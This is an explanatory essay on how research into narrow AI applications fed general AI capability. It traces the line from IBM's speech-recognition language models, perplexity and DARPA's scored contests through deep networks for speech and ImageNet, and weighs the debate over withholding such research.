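# How research on narrow AI applications feeds general AI capability, and what that means for publishing it

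## What it means for narrow AI research to be dual-use

Research in artificial intelligence (AI) has mostly focused on one task at a time, such as transcribing speech, translating French into English or planning delivery routes. In the past few years, developers have also built general systems, each a single program that translates, writes software, answers chemistry questions and handles many requests its makers never planned for. These systems draw heavily on the task-specific research. Most use the transformer, a design that researchers published in 2017 as a better way to translate, and some are trained using a calculation that other researchers had tested on delivery routes.

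It is hard to predict how a piece of research will eventually be used. A method published to improve a translator or a route planner can turn up years later in a general AI system. The translator itself may have been useful and fairly harmless, and readers of the paper were most likely thinking about translation. People who worry about the pace of general AI have therefore begun to ask whether such work is "dual-use", a term that already had two other meanings.

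### Three meanings of "dual-use"

In export control, dual-use items are those that can serve both civil and military purposes. The European Union's 2021 export regulation defines them this way and includes software and technology, according to the summary on EUR-Lex, the Union's legal database. The Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement among some forty states on arms-related exports, uses much the same definition. *Double-edged tech*, by the Centre for Future Generations, points out that both exempt software that is "generally available to the public". That exemption is an awkward fit for AI, where anyone can download quite powerful models.

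Biologists call research "dual-use" when it can bring both benefit and harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines dual-use science as research that people can use for good, for instance in healthcare, but could also misuse to develop weapons. In the best-known case, two teams described in 2012 how they had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it passed through the air between mammals. They argued that the knowledge would help protect the public from a pandemic, while critics replied that the experiments had made one more likely. The United States government applied this sense of the term to AI in 2023, when an executive order (since revoked) used "dual-use foundation models" for general models that might help someone make a biological weapon or break into computers. The Centre for Future Generations notes that the EU's AI Act does not use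 the term.

In the newest sense of dual-use, which pairs narrow with general, research done for one application also advances AI systems that do many other things. The closest earlier idea appears in *Some background for reasoning about dual-use alignment research*, an essay about work on making AI systems do what people intend. The essay describes nuclear technology as dual-use in itself, because the same technology can produce electricity or bombs. It describes other research as dual-use in "the tech tree sense", meaning that the research is a prerequisite for both good and bad later technologies.

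A translation method that ends up in a general system belongs on the tech tree for general AI. An export official can examine a machine tool and ask what it makes, and a biosafety board can ask what someone might do with a virus, but examining a translation system won't reveal that its method will later be used in a chatbot. Calling research dual-use in this sense is not yet an objection to it. General capability can help design a vaccine or write malware, and whether the world is better off with more of it sooner is a separate question.

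### Narrow applications and general capability

A narrow application is an AI system or research project aimed at one kind of task. Examples from Bengio and colleagues include ranking web search results, classifying animal species and playing chess. General capability is the ability of one AI system to do well on many unrelated tasks, including ones it was not built for.

The balance between narrow and general AI has shifted quickly. In 2021, AI100's *SQ5. What are the prospects for more general artificial intelligence?* could still say that all of the best AI applications were narrow. By early 2026, almost a billion people were using general-purpose systems, according to Bengio and colleagues. The line between the two is also less clear than the definitions suggest. Bengio and colleagues class AlphaFold 3, which predicts the shapes of biological molecules, as general-purpose because researchers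 can adapt such models to many other tasks in biology. So "narrow" is best taken as a description of what a project aims at, not of what other people later make of it.

### How these systems learn

Nearly all of these systems are neural networks, which consist of simple calculating units arranged in layers. Each unit takes in numbers from the layer before, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and passes a number on. The weights, together with a few other adjustable numbers, are the network's parameters, and a large network has billions of them. Training sets the parameters. The network processes an example, a formula measures how wrong the output is, and an algorithm shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. After enough examples, the early layers of a network trained on pictures respond to edges and simple shapes, and the deeper ones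 to faces or objects, though no programmer wrote rules for detecting them.

The main technical reason a method can move from one application to another is that a model's inputs are numbers, whether they encode sound, French sentences or a street map. A technique that makes training steadier or faster on one kind of data will often do the same on others, though by no means always.

*Key Claims in LLM Research Have a Long Tail of Footnotes* (Rogers and Luccioni, 2024) quotes a textbook definition of a language model as a model that assigns probabilities to upcoming words or to sequences of words. Such a model first learns by predicting an enormous body of text (pretraining), then receives further training that makes it useful (post-training). Post-training usually includes reinforcement learning, in which the model's attempts are scored and an algorithm makes higher-scoring behaviour more likely.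 A route planner can be scored on the length of its route, while a language model can be scored on whether it solves a mathematics problem correctly or on which of two replies a person prefers.

Compute is the amount of calculation needed to train or run a model. Pretraining a leading model uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, and Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing such a system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. At those prices, a method that achieves the same result with less compute is valuable whatever its inventor designed it for.

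### Measuring general capability

A measure of general capability would help show how much narrow research contributes to it. Researchers usually base such a measure on the fact that AI models that do well on one test tend to do well on others, even when the subjects look unrelated. Charles Spearman noticed the same pattern in people's test scores in 1904 and called the common element "general intelligence".

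In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) put the scores in a table with one row per model and one column per test. They standardised each column by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation (a measure of spread), so that easy and hard tests count alike. Then they extracted the first principal component, the weighted sum of the columns that varies most between models. A model's weighted sum is its capability score. Four invented models and three invented tests are enough to show the arithmetic.

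| Model | General knowledge (%) | Mathematics (%) | Programming (%) | Capability score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 10 | 35 | −1.79 |
| B | 50 | 40 | 20 | −0.87 |
| C | 70 | 20 | 65 | +0.50 |
| D | 80 | 50 | 80 | +2.17 |

The weights are 0.66 for general knowledge, 0.46 for mathematics and 0.59 for programming. Model B's standardised results are −0.63, +0.63 and −1.26, so its score is 0.66 × (−0.63) + 0.46 × 0.63 + 0.59 × (−1.26) = −0.87. The single score accounts for about 74% of the variation in the table. If the three tests were unrelated, it would account for about a third.

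Benchmark results support treating general capability as something one can measure, at least roughly. Using twelve tests, Ren and colleagues found that the first component captured 70.8% of the variation in scores among 26 models tuned for conversation, and 78.3% among 27 that had only been through pretraining. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) found 79.4% using twelve tests and 96 configurations of recent models. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found about half in a larger and patchier collection of scores.

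The table also shows that the overall score hides particular strengths, since model B beats model C by 20 points in mathematics but ranks below it. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), which combines many tests into a single scale, acknowledges that no single number can fully describe a model. When Epoch AI removed the main component, it found a small one that distinguished Anthropic's Claude models, which were strong at carrying out tasks on a computer but weaker at vision and mathematics. Specialisation may be growing. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that the first component's share fell from 92% among models of 2023 and early 2024 to 64% among those released from late 2024, when models trained to reason at length arrived. But the later group contained only four models, and Krakauer treats the result as provisional.

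The common factor could largely reflect model size and release date. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, expected the first component to stand in for model size, and Zhu found that release date alone explained about half of the variation in the leading factor. Newer models come with better methods, more data and more compute, and the score can't separate the effects of these. Test questions that leak into the training data also inflate scores, and Rogers and Luccioni document such leaks for several common tests.

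Epoch AI offers two possible explanations for why AI models' scores on different tests rise together. In the "deep" one, a single underlying ability governs performance everywhere, so developers who raise it improve everything. In the "contingent" one, models have many separate abilities, and developers pay to improve each because customers want all of them. Test scores look nearly the same either way, but the difference matters a lot for spillover, the passing of something from one application to AI in general. A borrowed method could improve every skill at once if the deep view is right, whereas under the contingent view developers would have to apply it skill by skill, with new data each time. Epoch AI takes the Claude pattern as slight evidence for the contingent view, which seems about right.

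The score's biggest limitation for judging research is that it describes finished general models. A route planner, for example, cannot be scored on a programming test. To learn whether a routing method adds to general capability, someone has to train two general models that differ only in whether they use the method, then compare them. Somebody must already have thought that the method might transfer before anyone can run that comparison. In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) wanted safety researchers to ask beforehand whether their work had "capabilities externalities", meaning side effects on general capability. The question is sensible, but some evidence suggests that people answer it badly. Ren and colleagues examined tests that researchers had designed to measure safety and found that many of them largely tracked general capability. They also reported that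 it was hard to tell in advance which ones would not.

### How narrow work reaches general systems

Spillover takes several routes, and a new method is only the most visible of them.

- Methods move when a technique built for one task turns out to work on others, as the transformer did when it went on from translation to image and speech recognition.
- Measures and shared tests move when a score devised for one application, such as a speech researcher's gauge of how uncertain a model is about the next word, becomes the yardstick for models in general.
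- Data moves when material that people collected or wrote for one purpose, such as public program code, becomes training material for models of many kinds.
- Hardware and engineering move when chips and software built for one job prove suited to another, and the graphics chips that now train most large models began as a way to draw pictures on screens.
- Evidence that scaling works moves when a narrow task shows that bigger networks with more data keep improving, which gives others a reason to pay for the same experiment elsewhere.
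- Money and trained people move when a narrow product's revenue pays for broader research, or when the engineers who built it take their skills to a company that builds general systems.

Methods are the easiest to trace, because papers cite one another. Money and people are much harder to trace, so a history written from publications will tend to overstate the importance of papers. Restricting publication would also slow some of these routes far more than others. For example, an engineer who has spent five years making speech recognition work would still take that knowledge to a new job.

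### What researchers can publish or withhold

Publishing also involves several decisions, since a team can release some parts of its work and withhold others. Suppose a team has built a better translator. The idea may be simple enough to pass on in a short conversation. The paper adds the design, the settings and the failed attempts, which saves others months of work. With the code, another team can run the same procedure without guessing at the details, and with the data it can train the translator again. Anyone who has the weights can use the translator at once, without paying for the training. Even if the team releases only its results, a rival who learns that the errors fell by half also learns that the attempt is worth making.

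Developers combine these layers in different ways. Anybody can download the weights of an open-weight model. Bengio and colleagues reserve "open source" for models whose essential components, such as weights, source code, training data and documentation, everyone is free to use, study, change and share, though they add that people still disagree about which components a developer must include. Misusing weights takes little further work, unlike misusing the other components. Developers cannot recall weights after release, and users can remove safeguards from them more easily than from a model that stays on the company's own computers.

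However, a model's capabilities can spread even if its developer never releases the weights. In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model using only the outputs of a stronger "teacher".

The parts of a narrow AI release that matter most for misuse usually matter least for spillover into general AI. Publishing a route planner's weights gives other people a route planner, while a paragraph on how its developers trained it gives them something to try on a language model. A rule that covered only weights would not restrict that paragraph.

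## 1971–2005: speech recognition gives AI the language model

Most of today's general AI systems are language models, and the language model began as one component of a speech recogniser. In *The Dawn of Statistical ASR and MT*, a 2009 award speech about automatic speech recognition (ASR) and machine translation (MT), Frederick Jelinek recalled that IBM took up the research because it worried that customers might one day stop needing better computers if the machines kept getting faster. Somebody suggested that speech recognition would use up a lot of computing cycles. A task force studied the idea in 1971 and recommended a research group, which started work in early 1972. Only four of its early members knew anything about speech. Jelinek, an information theorist at Cornell University, had phoned a friend at IBM to ask about a summer job, and by the end of that summer he was running the group.

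### Speech as a noisy channel

Information theory deals with recovering a message after it has passed through an unreliable channel, such as a crackling telephone line. Jelinek and his colleague Lalit Bahl had both written doctoral theses in the subject, and they saw speech recognition as a problem of this kind. The speaker has a string of words, W, in mind. Speaking and recording turn W into acoustic data, A. In IBM's first system, A was a sequence of symbols from an alphabet of 200, one for each hundredth of a second. The recogniser has to work out W from A alone.

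The best guess is the string with the highest probability given the sound, P(W|A). Bayes' theorem rewrites this as P(A|W) × P(W) / P(A). Since P(A) is the same for every candidate string, it cannot change which one wins, and the recogniser can look for

Ŵ = argmax P(A|W) P(W)

where "argmax" means the W that makes the product largest.

The first factor, P(A|W), is the acoustic model, which gives the probability of the sound A if the speaker said W. IBM built it from hidden Markov models, which represent a word as a chain of unseen states, each with probabilities of producing different sounds and of moving to the next state. The second factor, P(W), is the language model, which gives the probability that someone would say W, regardless of the sound. Suppose the sound fits "please chip the order" 1.5 times as well as "please ship the order", but the language model gives the "ship" sentence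 100 times the probability. Multiplying the two factors makes the "ship" sentence about 67 times as probable as the "chip" sentence.

Jelinek's group coined both terms. Splitting the problem this way also let the language model learn from written text alone, which was far more plentiful than transcribed speech.

### Counting words in threes

The first experiments used an artificial grammar whose probabilities the researchers had set themselves, so they knew P(W) exactly. Around 1978 they moved on to real sentences from IBM's internal correspondence, with a vocabulary of 5,000 words, and had to estimate P(W). They assumed they would need English grammar in some way. A linguist in the group had promised to "just make a little grammar", but never did. John Cocke, an IBM computer designer, suggested trigrams instead.

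The probability of a sentence is exactly the probability of its first word, times that of the second given the first, times that of the third given the first two, and so on. Long histories almost never occur twice, however, so counting what followed them is useless. Jelinek described the art of language modelling as sorting histories into classes that a model can treat as equivalent. A trigram model puts all histories that end in the same two words into one class, and estimates the next word from counts C in a large body of text:

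P(w₃ | w₁, w₂) ≈ C(w₁, w₂, w₃) / C(w₁, w₂)

If "ship the" appears 200 times and "ship the order" 30 times, the estimate for "order" is 0.15. But a vocabulary of 5,000 words allows 125 billion trigrams, and most will be missing from any text IBM could collect. If "ship the lathe" never appears, the estimate for "lathe" after "ship the" is zero. One zero makes the whole product zero, so the recogniser cannot output a sentence containing that phrase, however clearly someone says it.

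The group repaired this by interpolation, mixing the trigram frequency with the frequencies for word pairs and single words:

P(w₃ | w₁, w₂) = λ₃ f(w₃ | w₁, w₂) + λ₂ f(w₃ | w₂) + λ₁ f(w₃)

The weights λ are never negative and add up to 1. If they are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and "lathe" follows "the" 0.02% of the time and makes up 0.001% of all words, the estimate is 0 + 0.00006 + 0.000001, or about 0.00006. This is tiny, but because it is no longer zero, the recognizer can choose "lathe" when the recording is clear.

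The weights have to be chosen using text that was not used for the counts. Every trigram in the counted text has a count, so fitting the weights to that text would put all the weight on trigrams. *An Estimate of an Upper Bound for the Entropy of English* (Brown, Della Pietra and colleagues, 1992) describes the IBM procedure, which sets aside a smaller "held-out" portion of the training text and picks the weights that predict it best. The weights also vary, with more on the trigram when its first two words are a common pair.

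### Perplexity

IBM also wanted a way to measure how hard a recognition task was. In 1971 the US military's research agency, ARPA (later DARPA), had begun funding a parallel speech project at several universities and companies. Its participants described their tasks by "branching factor", the average number of words that could come next. Jelinek calls this a false measure. It counts the possible words without accounting for how likely each one is.

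IBM's replacement was perplexity, which is 2 to the power of the entropy. Entropy measures average uncertainty in bits. For a single choice it is H = −Σ p log₂ p, summed over the options. If four words can come next, with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, then

H = ½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 + ⅛ × 3 + ⅛ × 3 = 1.75 bits

and the perplexity is 2^1.75, or about 3.4. Four equally likely words would give 2 bits and a perplexity of 4. So perplexity is the number of equally likely options that would be as hard to choose between, while the branching factor is 4 in both cases. For whole sentences, researchers use the average entropy per word, so that length alone doesn't make a sentence count as harder.

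IBM's test grammar produced nonsense such as "Some matters survive never between those systems", and had a perplexity of about 7. The grammar for ARPA's task produced sensible-looking questions about warships, and had a perplexity of 2. Guessing the next word was clearly much easier in the ARPA task, although Jelinek was comparing his own project with a competitor's and concedes that perplexity leaves out how alike the words sound.

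Researchers can also use perplexity to grade a language model. They give the model a text it has not seen, record the probability it assigned to each actual next word, and average the negative base-2 logarithms of those probabilities. This average is the cross-entropy, and 2 raised to that power is the model's perplexity on the text. Pretraining a general model today means lowering essentially this number. OpenAI was still using perplexity in 2026.

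Brown and colleagues trained a trigram model on 583 million words and tested it on the Brown Corpus, a standard sample of about a million words of printed English. They measured a cross-entropy of 1.75 bits per character, by coincidence the same figure as in the example above. A standard compression program of the time needed 4.43 bits. They insisted that the model be built without knowledge of the test text, because such knowledge would make the result misleading. Tests of general AI now face the same problem when test material appears in the training data. They also pointed out that lowering a model's cross-entropy directly improves speech recognition, translation, handwriting recognition and spelling correction, and that training on more text was a simple way to do it.

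That is a good part of the later recipe for general AI, published in 1992. It did not look like one at the time, because in each of those uses the language model only helped another program choose between candidates. Brown and colleagues wrote that the trigram "seems almost moronic" from a linguistic point of view, and they expected research on grammar and meaning to produce better predictions. Jelinek's group had also been sure that a grammatical approach would work better.

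### From speech to translation

In the mid-1980s Jelinek and Robert Mercer spent their after-lunch walks discussing where else their methods might work. They came up with machine translation and the stock market. The group began on translation in 1987, with a formula that differed from the speech one only in its letters:

Ê = argmax P(F|E) P(E)

F is the French sentence and E a possible English translation. The formula treats F as if its writer had thought of an English sentence that came out garbled as French. P(F|E) now describes how English turns into French, while P(E) is a language model of English, as before. To estimate P(F|E), the group, none of whom spoke French when they started, needed a large set of sentences in both languages, and the Canadian parliament published its proceedings in English and French.

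The field did not welcome the idea. An anonymous reviewer for the 1988 Coling conference on computational linguistics wrote that researchers had recognised the statistical approach as mistaken by 1950, and added, "The crude force of computers is not science." The group published its method in 1990, and in 2009 Jelinek described the statistical approach as clearly dominant in both speech and translation.

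The spillover was unusually complete, since the method, the measure and much of the engineering all carried over. The people who made the transfer knew the speech system thoroughly and deliberately looked for a second application, though again a narrow one.

### DARPA's shared data and scored competitions

The statistical approach might have remained an IBM speciality if the US government had not changed how it funded research. In 1969 John Pierce, an executive at Bell Labs, compared the appeal of speech recognition to that of schemes for turning water into gasoline. *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024) reports that his attack largely stopped funding for the field until the mid-1980s. Meanwhile, DARPA gave large grants to a few well-connected AI laboratories and had no systematic way to judge the results.

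In 1985 a DARPA programme manager, Allen Sears, proposed a competition. Every team would run its system on the same recordings, new to all of them, and the system that transcribed the most words correctly would win the grant. The teams would have to share their methods. Sears's colleague Charles Wayne ran the first contest in 1987, between a system of hand-written rules from Carnegie Mellon University and a hidden Markov model from the company BBN. The statistical system won narrowly, to everyone's surprise, and won easily the next year, when five more teams joined. Linguists had dismissed such models as "dumb engineering", one of BBN's scientists told Koch and Peterson, and argument had not settled the dispute.

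In 1987, Jelinek visited DARPA to explain why American researchers needed a large shared collection of text, and DARPA gave Wayne the job of organising it. Jelinek thought IBM should not host the collection, because anyone who owned useful text would charge such a rich company too much. The effort led to the Linguistic Data Consortium at the University of Pennsylvania.

Scored competitions soon spread to computer vision and information retrieval. Over time, beating the best previous score became almost a requirement for publishing in the main machine learning venues, so the safest way to get a paper accepted was to start from the current winner and improve it slightly. Koch and Peterson argue that the focus on scores later favoured deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers. A table of accuracy scores doesn't show how easy a method is to explain or how little data it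 needs. Earlier papers had often plotted accuracy against the number of training examples, which favoured methods that needed little data, but score tables largely replaced those plots. Researchers found that bigger networks trained on more data kept scoring higher, and the scores did not reflect the extra data or the difficulty of explaining the networks.

Koch and Peterson base their account on 45 interviews and about 90,000 papers from 1993 to 2018, in which work on neural networks rises sharply in 2013 while work on rival methods stays flat. The timing suggests that competitions were only part of the cause, since they had been running for 25 years by then, and for most of that period several families of methods had done about equally well. Fast chips and large datasets then became more available. The competitions made the advantage of size visible to everyone at once and gave researchers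 a strong reason to pursue it.

### The case that narrow successes lead nowhere

In hindsight, the progress from narrow to general AI looks smoother than it did at the time. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued for decades that narrow AI would not lead to general AI. In *A History of First Step Fallacies* (2012), he credits the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel with naming the mistake. Calling something a first step assumes that a last step exists and that it lies in the same direction. Dreyfus's brother Stuart, a computer scientist, compared AI's claims to saying that the first primate to climb a tree had taken a step towards the moon.

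If Dreyfus was right, there was no dual-use problem, because narrow research would simply produce more narrow systems. This is plausible because the features that make a task narrow are often what make it solvable. In chess, everything that matters is on the board, the rules never change and a program can check whether it has won. A program that exploits those features gets better at chess without getting better at situations that lack them, which include most of ordinary life.

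IBM's chess computer, Deep Blue, is the best example of narrow AI work that was of very little use for anything else. In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of AI's founders, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. It examined about 200 million positions a second on chips designed for chess, and judged them with a formula that experts had helped to tune. It was a triumph of engineering, but its chips could not be used for other tasks such as transcribing speech.

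Expert systems, which applied if-then rules written by specialists, had an even worse record. They worked well enough on limited jobs such as sorting bank loans, and investors in the 1980s funded much more ambitious systems. But people had to enter every piece of knowledge by hand. One medical system diagnosed a man with a disease of the female reproductive organs because nobody had entered the fact that men cannot have one. The industry collapsed at the end of the decade.

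A historian who works backwards from today's general systems will find the trigram but miss cases like these, and so will overstate how common spillover was. Research on games can still feed general AI, however. In the 1950s Arthur Samuel, also at IBM, wrote a checkers program that improved by playing. Koch and Peterson describe it as the basis for reinforcement learning, which developers now use in post-training. Deep Blue was by far the greater sporting achievement, but Samuel's program contributed a way of learning, which can work on another task if someone supplies new experience and a new score.

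Dreyfus's argument still holds as a point of logic, since success at one task is weak evidence about the next, but it has failed as a claim about AI. In 2012 he still saw no reason to think that researchers were making progress towards AI, or that AI was even possible. General systems now exist, and they grew out of predicting the next word. Dreyfus was largely right about programs made of hand-written rules and representations, which he criticized most fiercely. In the journal *Daedalus*, Dreyfus and Dreyfus had distinguished a school of AI that used logic from one that used statistics, and it was the statistical methods that carried over to general systems.

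The remaining argument is uncomfortable for anyone who wants to govern research. In 1980, a sensible observer would have had little reason to pick trigram counts over chess programs or expert systems as the first step towards general AI.

### Joy, Kurzweil and giving up research

The first prominent dispute about whether to stop such research took place while general AI was still a distant prospect. Joy (2000), in *Why the future doesn't need us*, warned about genetic engineering, nanotechnology (building things atom by atom) and intelligent robots. The warning got a lot of attention because Joy was chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems. He mainly feared that all three technologies could copy themselves, and that small groups could misuse them with knowledge alone. He expected each technology to develop through "small, individually sensible advances" that added up to great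 power and danger.

Joy's remedy was "relinquishment", by which he meant not developing the most dangerous technologies and "limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge". His precedent was biological weapons, which the United States gave up unilaterally before an international convention banned them in 1972. He admitted that compliance would be harder to check this time, because inspectors have to tell forbidden work from legitimate work, and these technologies do not divide neatly into commercial and military uses. He wanted inspections on an unprecedented scale, and he wanted scientists to adopt a code of ethics and be willing to blow the whistle.

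Ray Kurzweil, an inventor whose company had built speech recognition software with Markov models, agreed with Joy about much of the danger, but in *Promise and Peril* (Kurzweil, 2000) he asked, "At what level are we to relinquish technology?" He argued that giving up a whole field such as nanotechnology was unworkable, because it was the result of a general trend towards smaller devices, which countless projects were pursuing for different purposes. He also argued that a ban would drive the work underground and leave it to the least responsible people. He accepted "fine-grained" relinquishment, such as a rule against building machines that can copy themselves in the natural environment.

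In this exchange in 2000, Kurzweil made the point about many scattered projects only for nanotechnology. He extended it to AI five years later in *The Singularity Is Near*, where he pointed to the hundreds of narrow AI applications already at work, from routing phone calls to reading electrocardiograms. He expected these applications to become steadily less narrow and human-level AI to emerge from many separate efforts. He also expected the new technologies as a whole to arrive through hundreds of small steps, each benign in itself. He thought only a worldwide totalitarian system could stop that, and that even such a system would probably fail.

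The computer scientist Bill Hibbard objected in his *Review of The Singularity is Near by Ray Kurzweil* that democracies already manage dangerous technologies through rules they agree on collectively. He thought AI was more dangerous than nuclear weapons or viruses and so needed the same safeguards. That is a fair reply to anyone who thinks regulation is hopeless, but it leaves open whether the rules should cover finished systems or the research that leads to them.

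The IBM story mostly supports Kurzweil's view of the research. A project meant to keep customers buying computers produced the language model, and no plausible ban on dangerous AI would have covered it. He was wrong to expect the crucial methods to come from studying the brain. More secrecy would probably have slowed the spread of the approach, since IBM chose to let its researchers teach their methods in courses in Italy, in Austria and at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and DARPA chose to make sharing a condition of entering its contests. But the approach would hardly have disappeared, because two graduate students at Carnegie Mellon, James and Janet Baker, had built a recogniser with hidden Markov models by 1975.

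Kurzweil's position also has a gap. His examples of fine-grained relinquishment concern machines that copy themselves, a feature an inspector could look for, but he offered no equivalent for AI. He also maintained that nobody can predict the success of a single project, only the overall trend, much as physicists can predict the behaviour of a gas but not the path of one molecule. If that is right, fine-grained relinquishment gives regulators very little basis for choosing which AI research to stop. In 1978, for example, a regulator would have had to single out an IBM group that was counting words in office letters from all the other computer science of the time.

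## 2009–2017: speech and image recognition show that larger networks keep improving

In 2009 most speech recognisers still combined an acoustic model and a language model, the design IBM's group had introduced in the 1970s. Over the next three years several laboratories rebuilt the acoustic model as a deep neural network, and errors fell sharply. Some of the researchers also noticed that the networks kept improving as they grew. Companies later spent enormous sums on general systems because of this observation.

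### A new acoustic model

Speech recognisers had long used Gaussian mixtures, which describe a hidden state's typical sounds as a sum of bell curves, to judge how well a short slice of sound fitted each state. Researchers had tried neural networks for this around 1990, with little success. Hinton, Deng and colleagues (2012), in *Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition*, explain that the computers and training methods of the time could not handle many layers and a lot of audio. A network with a single layer between input and output did not beat the mixtures by enough to matter. Their article is a joint account by groups at the University of Toronto, Microsoft, Google and IBM.

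The new networks took in about 11 slices at a time and gave a probability for each of what could be thousands of states. That is P(state | sound), whereas the recogniser's formula uses P(sound | state). By Bayes' theorem, dividing by how common each state is converts the first into the second, up to a constant. Suppose the network gives silence a probability of 0.3 and one part of an "sh" sound 0.1, but silence fills 20% of the training audio and that part of "sh" only 0.1%. Dividing gives 1.5 for silence and 100 for "sh", so the slice is much better evidence for "sh". The rest of the recogniser, including the language model that counted words, stayed the same, so researchers could compare the errors directly.

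The first success came in 2009 on TIMIT, a small set of recorded sentences in which systems try to identify individual speech sounds. The gain was modest, with an error rate that eventually reached 20.7%, against 21.7% for the best conventional system. It carried over to harder material, which gains on TIMIT don't always do. Hinton and colleagues collected results from five larger tasks, shown here as the percentage of words wrong (for Bing, of sentences wrong).

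| Task | Hours of training audio | Gaussian mixtures | Deep network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switchboard telephone calls | 309 | 27.4 | 18.5 |
| Google voice input | 5,870 | 16.0 (with far more audio) | 12.3 |
| Bing voice search | 24 | 36.2 | 30.4 |
| YouTube videos | 1,400 | 52.3 | 47.6 |
| English broadcast news | 50 | 18.8 | 17.5 |

The improvement ranged from about 7% fewer errors on broadcast news to a third fewer on Switchboard. A conventional system needed about 2,000 hours of audio and several extra processing steps to match the Switchboard result. That result came from Microsoft and was reported in *Conversational Speech Transcription Using Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks* (Seide, Li and Yu, 2011). It built on work that George Dahl, a Toronto student, helped to start there as an intern. Chang (2011) reports in *Speech Recognition Leaps Forward* that training took about 20 days.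 Frank Seide was hoping for a gain of 16 to 20%, and he tested the latest version every few hours as it went past that. Two years later, in *Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks for Large Vocabulary Speech Recognition*, Seide (2013) put the gain at over 40% and called it arguably the largest from any single technology in the field.

The researchers were less sure which part of the method caused the improvement. The Toronto method began with "generative pretraining", in which the network learned to model recorded sound one layer at a time, without transcripts, before learning to recognise speech. This stage revived interest in deep networks, but it lowered the Switchboard error by less than one percentage point. A speech engineer in 2012 could reasonably have dropped it. Developers of language models later returned to training in two stages, using a different technique, and in their systems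 the first stage uses most of the data.

### The 2012 ImageNet contest

Image recognition also had scored competitions like those DARPA had started for speech. From 2010, teams in the ImageNet challenge trained on the same 1.2 million photographs and sorted new ones into 1,000 categories. Each photograph had only one official label, even if it showed both a strawberry and an apple, so a system could make five guesses and was counted right if any of them matched the label. The top-5 error is the share of photographs for which all five guesses were wrong.

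In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, also at Toronto, entered a deep network in the ImageNet challenge. Its error rate was 16.4%, compared with 26.2% for the best rival, according to the organisers' report, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014). With extra training images, the network reached 15.3%. The winner in 2010 had an error rate of 28.2%, so the network's lead of almost ten percentage points was about five times what the older methods had gained in two years.

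*ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2017, a reprint of their original paper) describes a network with 60 million parameters and five convolutional layers. A convolutional layer slides one small set of weights across the whole picture, so what it learns about an edge in one corner also applies in the others. Yann LeCun and colleagues had already used such networks in 1989 to read handwritten zip codes. The later network differed mainly in having more labelled pictures to train on and faster hardware.

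Later winners used deeper networks. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) reports that top-5 error fell to 6.7% in 2014, 3.57% in 2015 and 2.25% in 2017, and puts a trained person's error at about 5%. The organisers retired the classification contest after 2017. The 2015 winner, ResNet, came in versions with up to 152 layers, compared with eight in the 2012 network. Its designers made networks this deep trainable by adding connections that let signals bypass layers. The transformer also uses these connections.

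### Chips made for games

Both groups of researchers relied on graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that draw three-dimensional scenes in computer games. To draw a scene, a GPU repeats the same arithmetic for a huge number of points, and the calculation for one point doesn't depend on the result for another. Running a neural network involves similar arithmetic. A layer of 2,048 units that takes input from another 2,048 requires about 4.2 million multiplications for each slice of sound, and the GPU can do them in any order or all at once. Chang reports that a 2011 graphics card could handle almost 500 such calculations simultaneously.

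Hinton and colleagues estimated that graphics chips made training between ten and a hundred times faster. A 20-day run on a graphics chip would therefore take an ordinary processor between seven months and five and a half years. Few researchers would start an experiment that long, and nobody could run the dozens of variations needed to find a good design. People who bought cards to play games had paid for much of this hardware, so even a strict rule on AI research would not have covered one of the things the field most needed.

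### Deep Speech

In 2012, neural networks were still one part of a complicated speech recogniser. Baidu, the Chinese search company, set out to replace nearly all of the recogniser with a single network. *Deep Speech* (2014) describes that network, which takes in a spectrogram (the strength of each pitch over time) and outputs letters. It uses no pronunciation dictionary and no predefined set of individual speech sounds.

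Transcripts don't show when each letter was spoken, so Baidu used connectionist temporal classification, a method that Alex Graves and colleagues had published in 2006. At every time step the network outputs a letter or a blank. A rule then merges repeated letters and deletes the blanks, so that "cc-a-tt" and "-caat-" both become "cat". Training raises the combined probability of all sequences that reduce to the correct transcript, so the network learns the timing without timing labels.

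The other obstacle was getting enough data. Baidu recorded 5,000 hours of people reading aloud and mixed in noise from online videos. It also played loud noise through the readers' headphones, because people change their voices when they talk over noise. Baidu added two collections of telephone calls, Switchboard and Fisher, from the Linguistic Data Consortium, which had grown out of DARPA's effort to share data.

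Deep Speech had an error rate of 16.0% on the full Switchboard Hub5'00 test, a standard set of telephone conversations, compared with 18.4% for the best previously published result. But when Baidu trained its network on only the 300 hours of Switchboard, the error rate was 25.9%, while a conventional recogniser with a deep acoustic model reached 20.5% with the same training data. Training the conventional system on the 2,000 hours of Fisher instead lowered its error rate only to 19.9%. Training Deep Speech on both collections lowered its error rate by almost ten points, though part of that gain came from averaging four networks. A test using only a typical dataset of the time would therefore have made Deep Speech's simpler design look worse.

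Deep Speech still needed IBM's other component, a language model based on counts of word sequences. On its own, the network produced spellings such as "arther n tickets for the game", which the language model corrected to "are there any tickets for the game".

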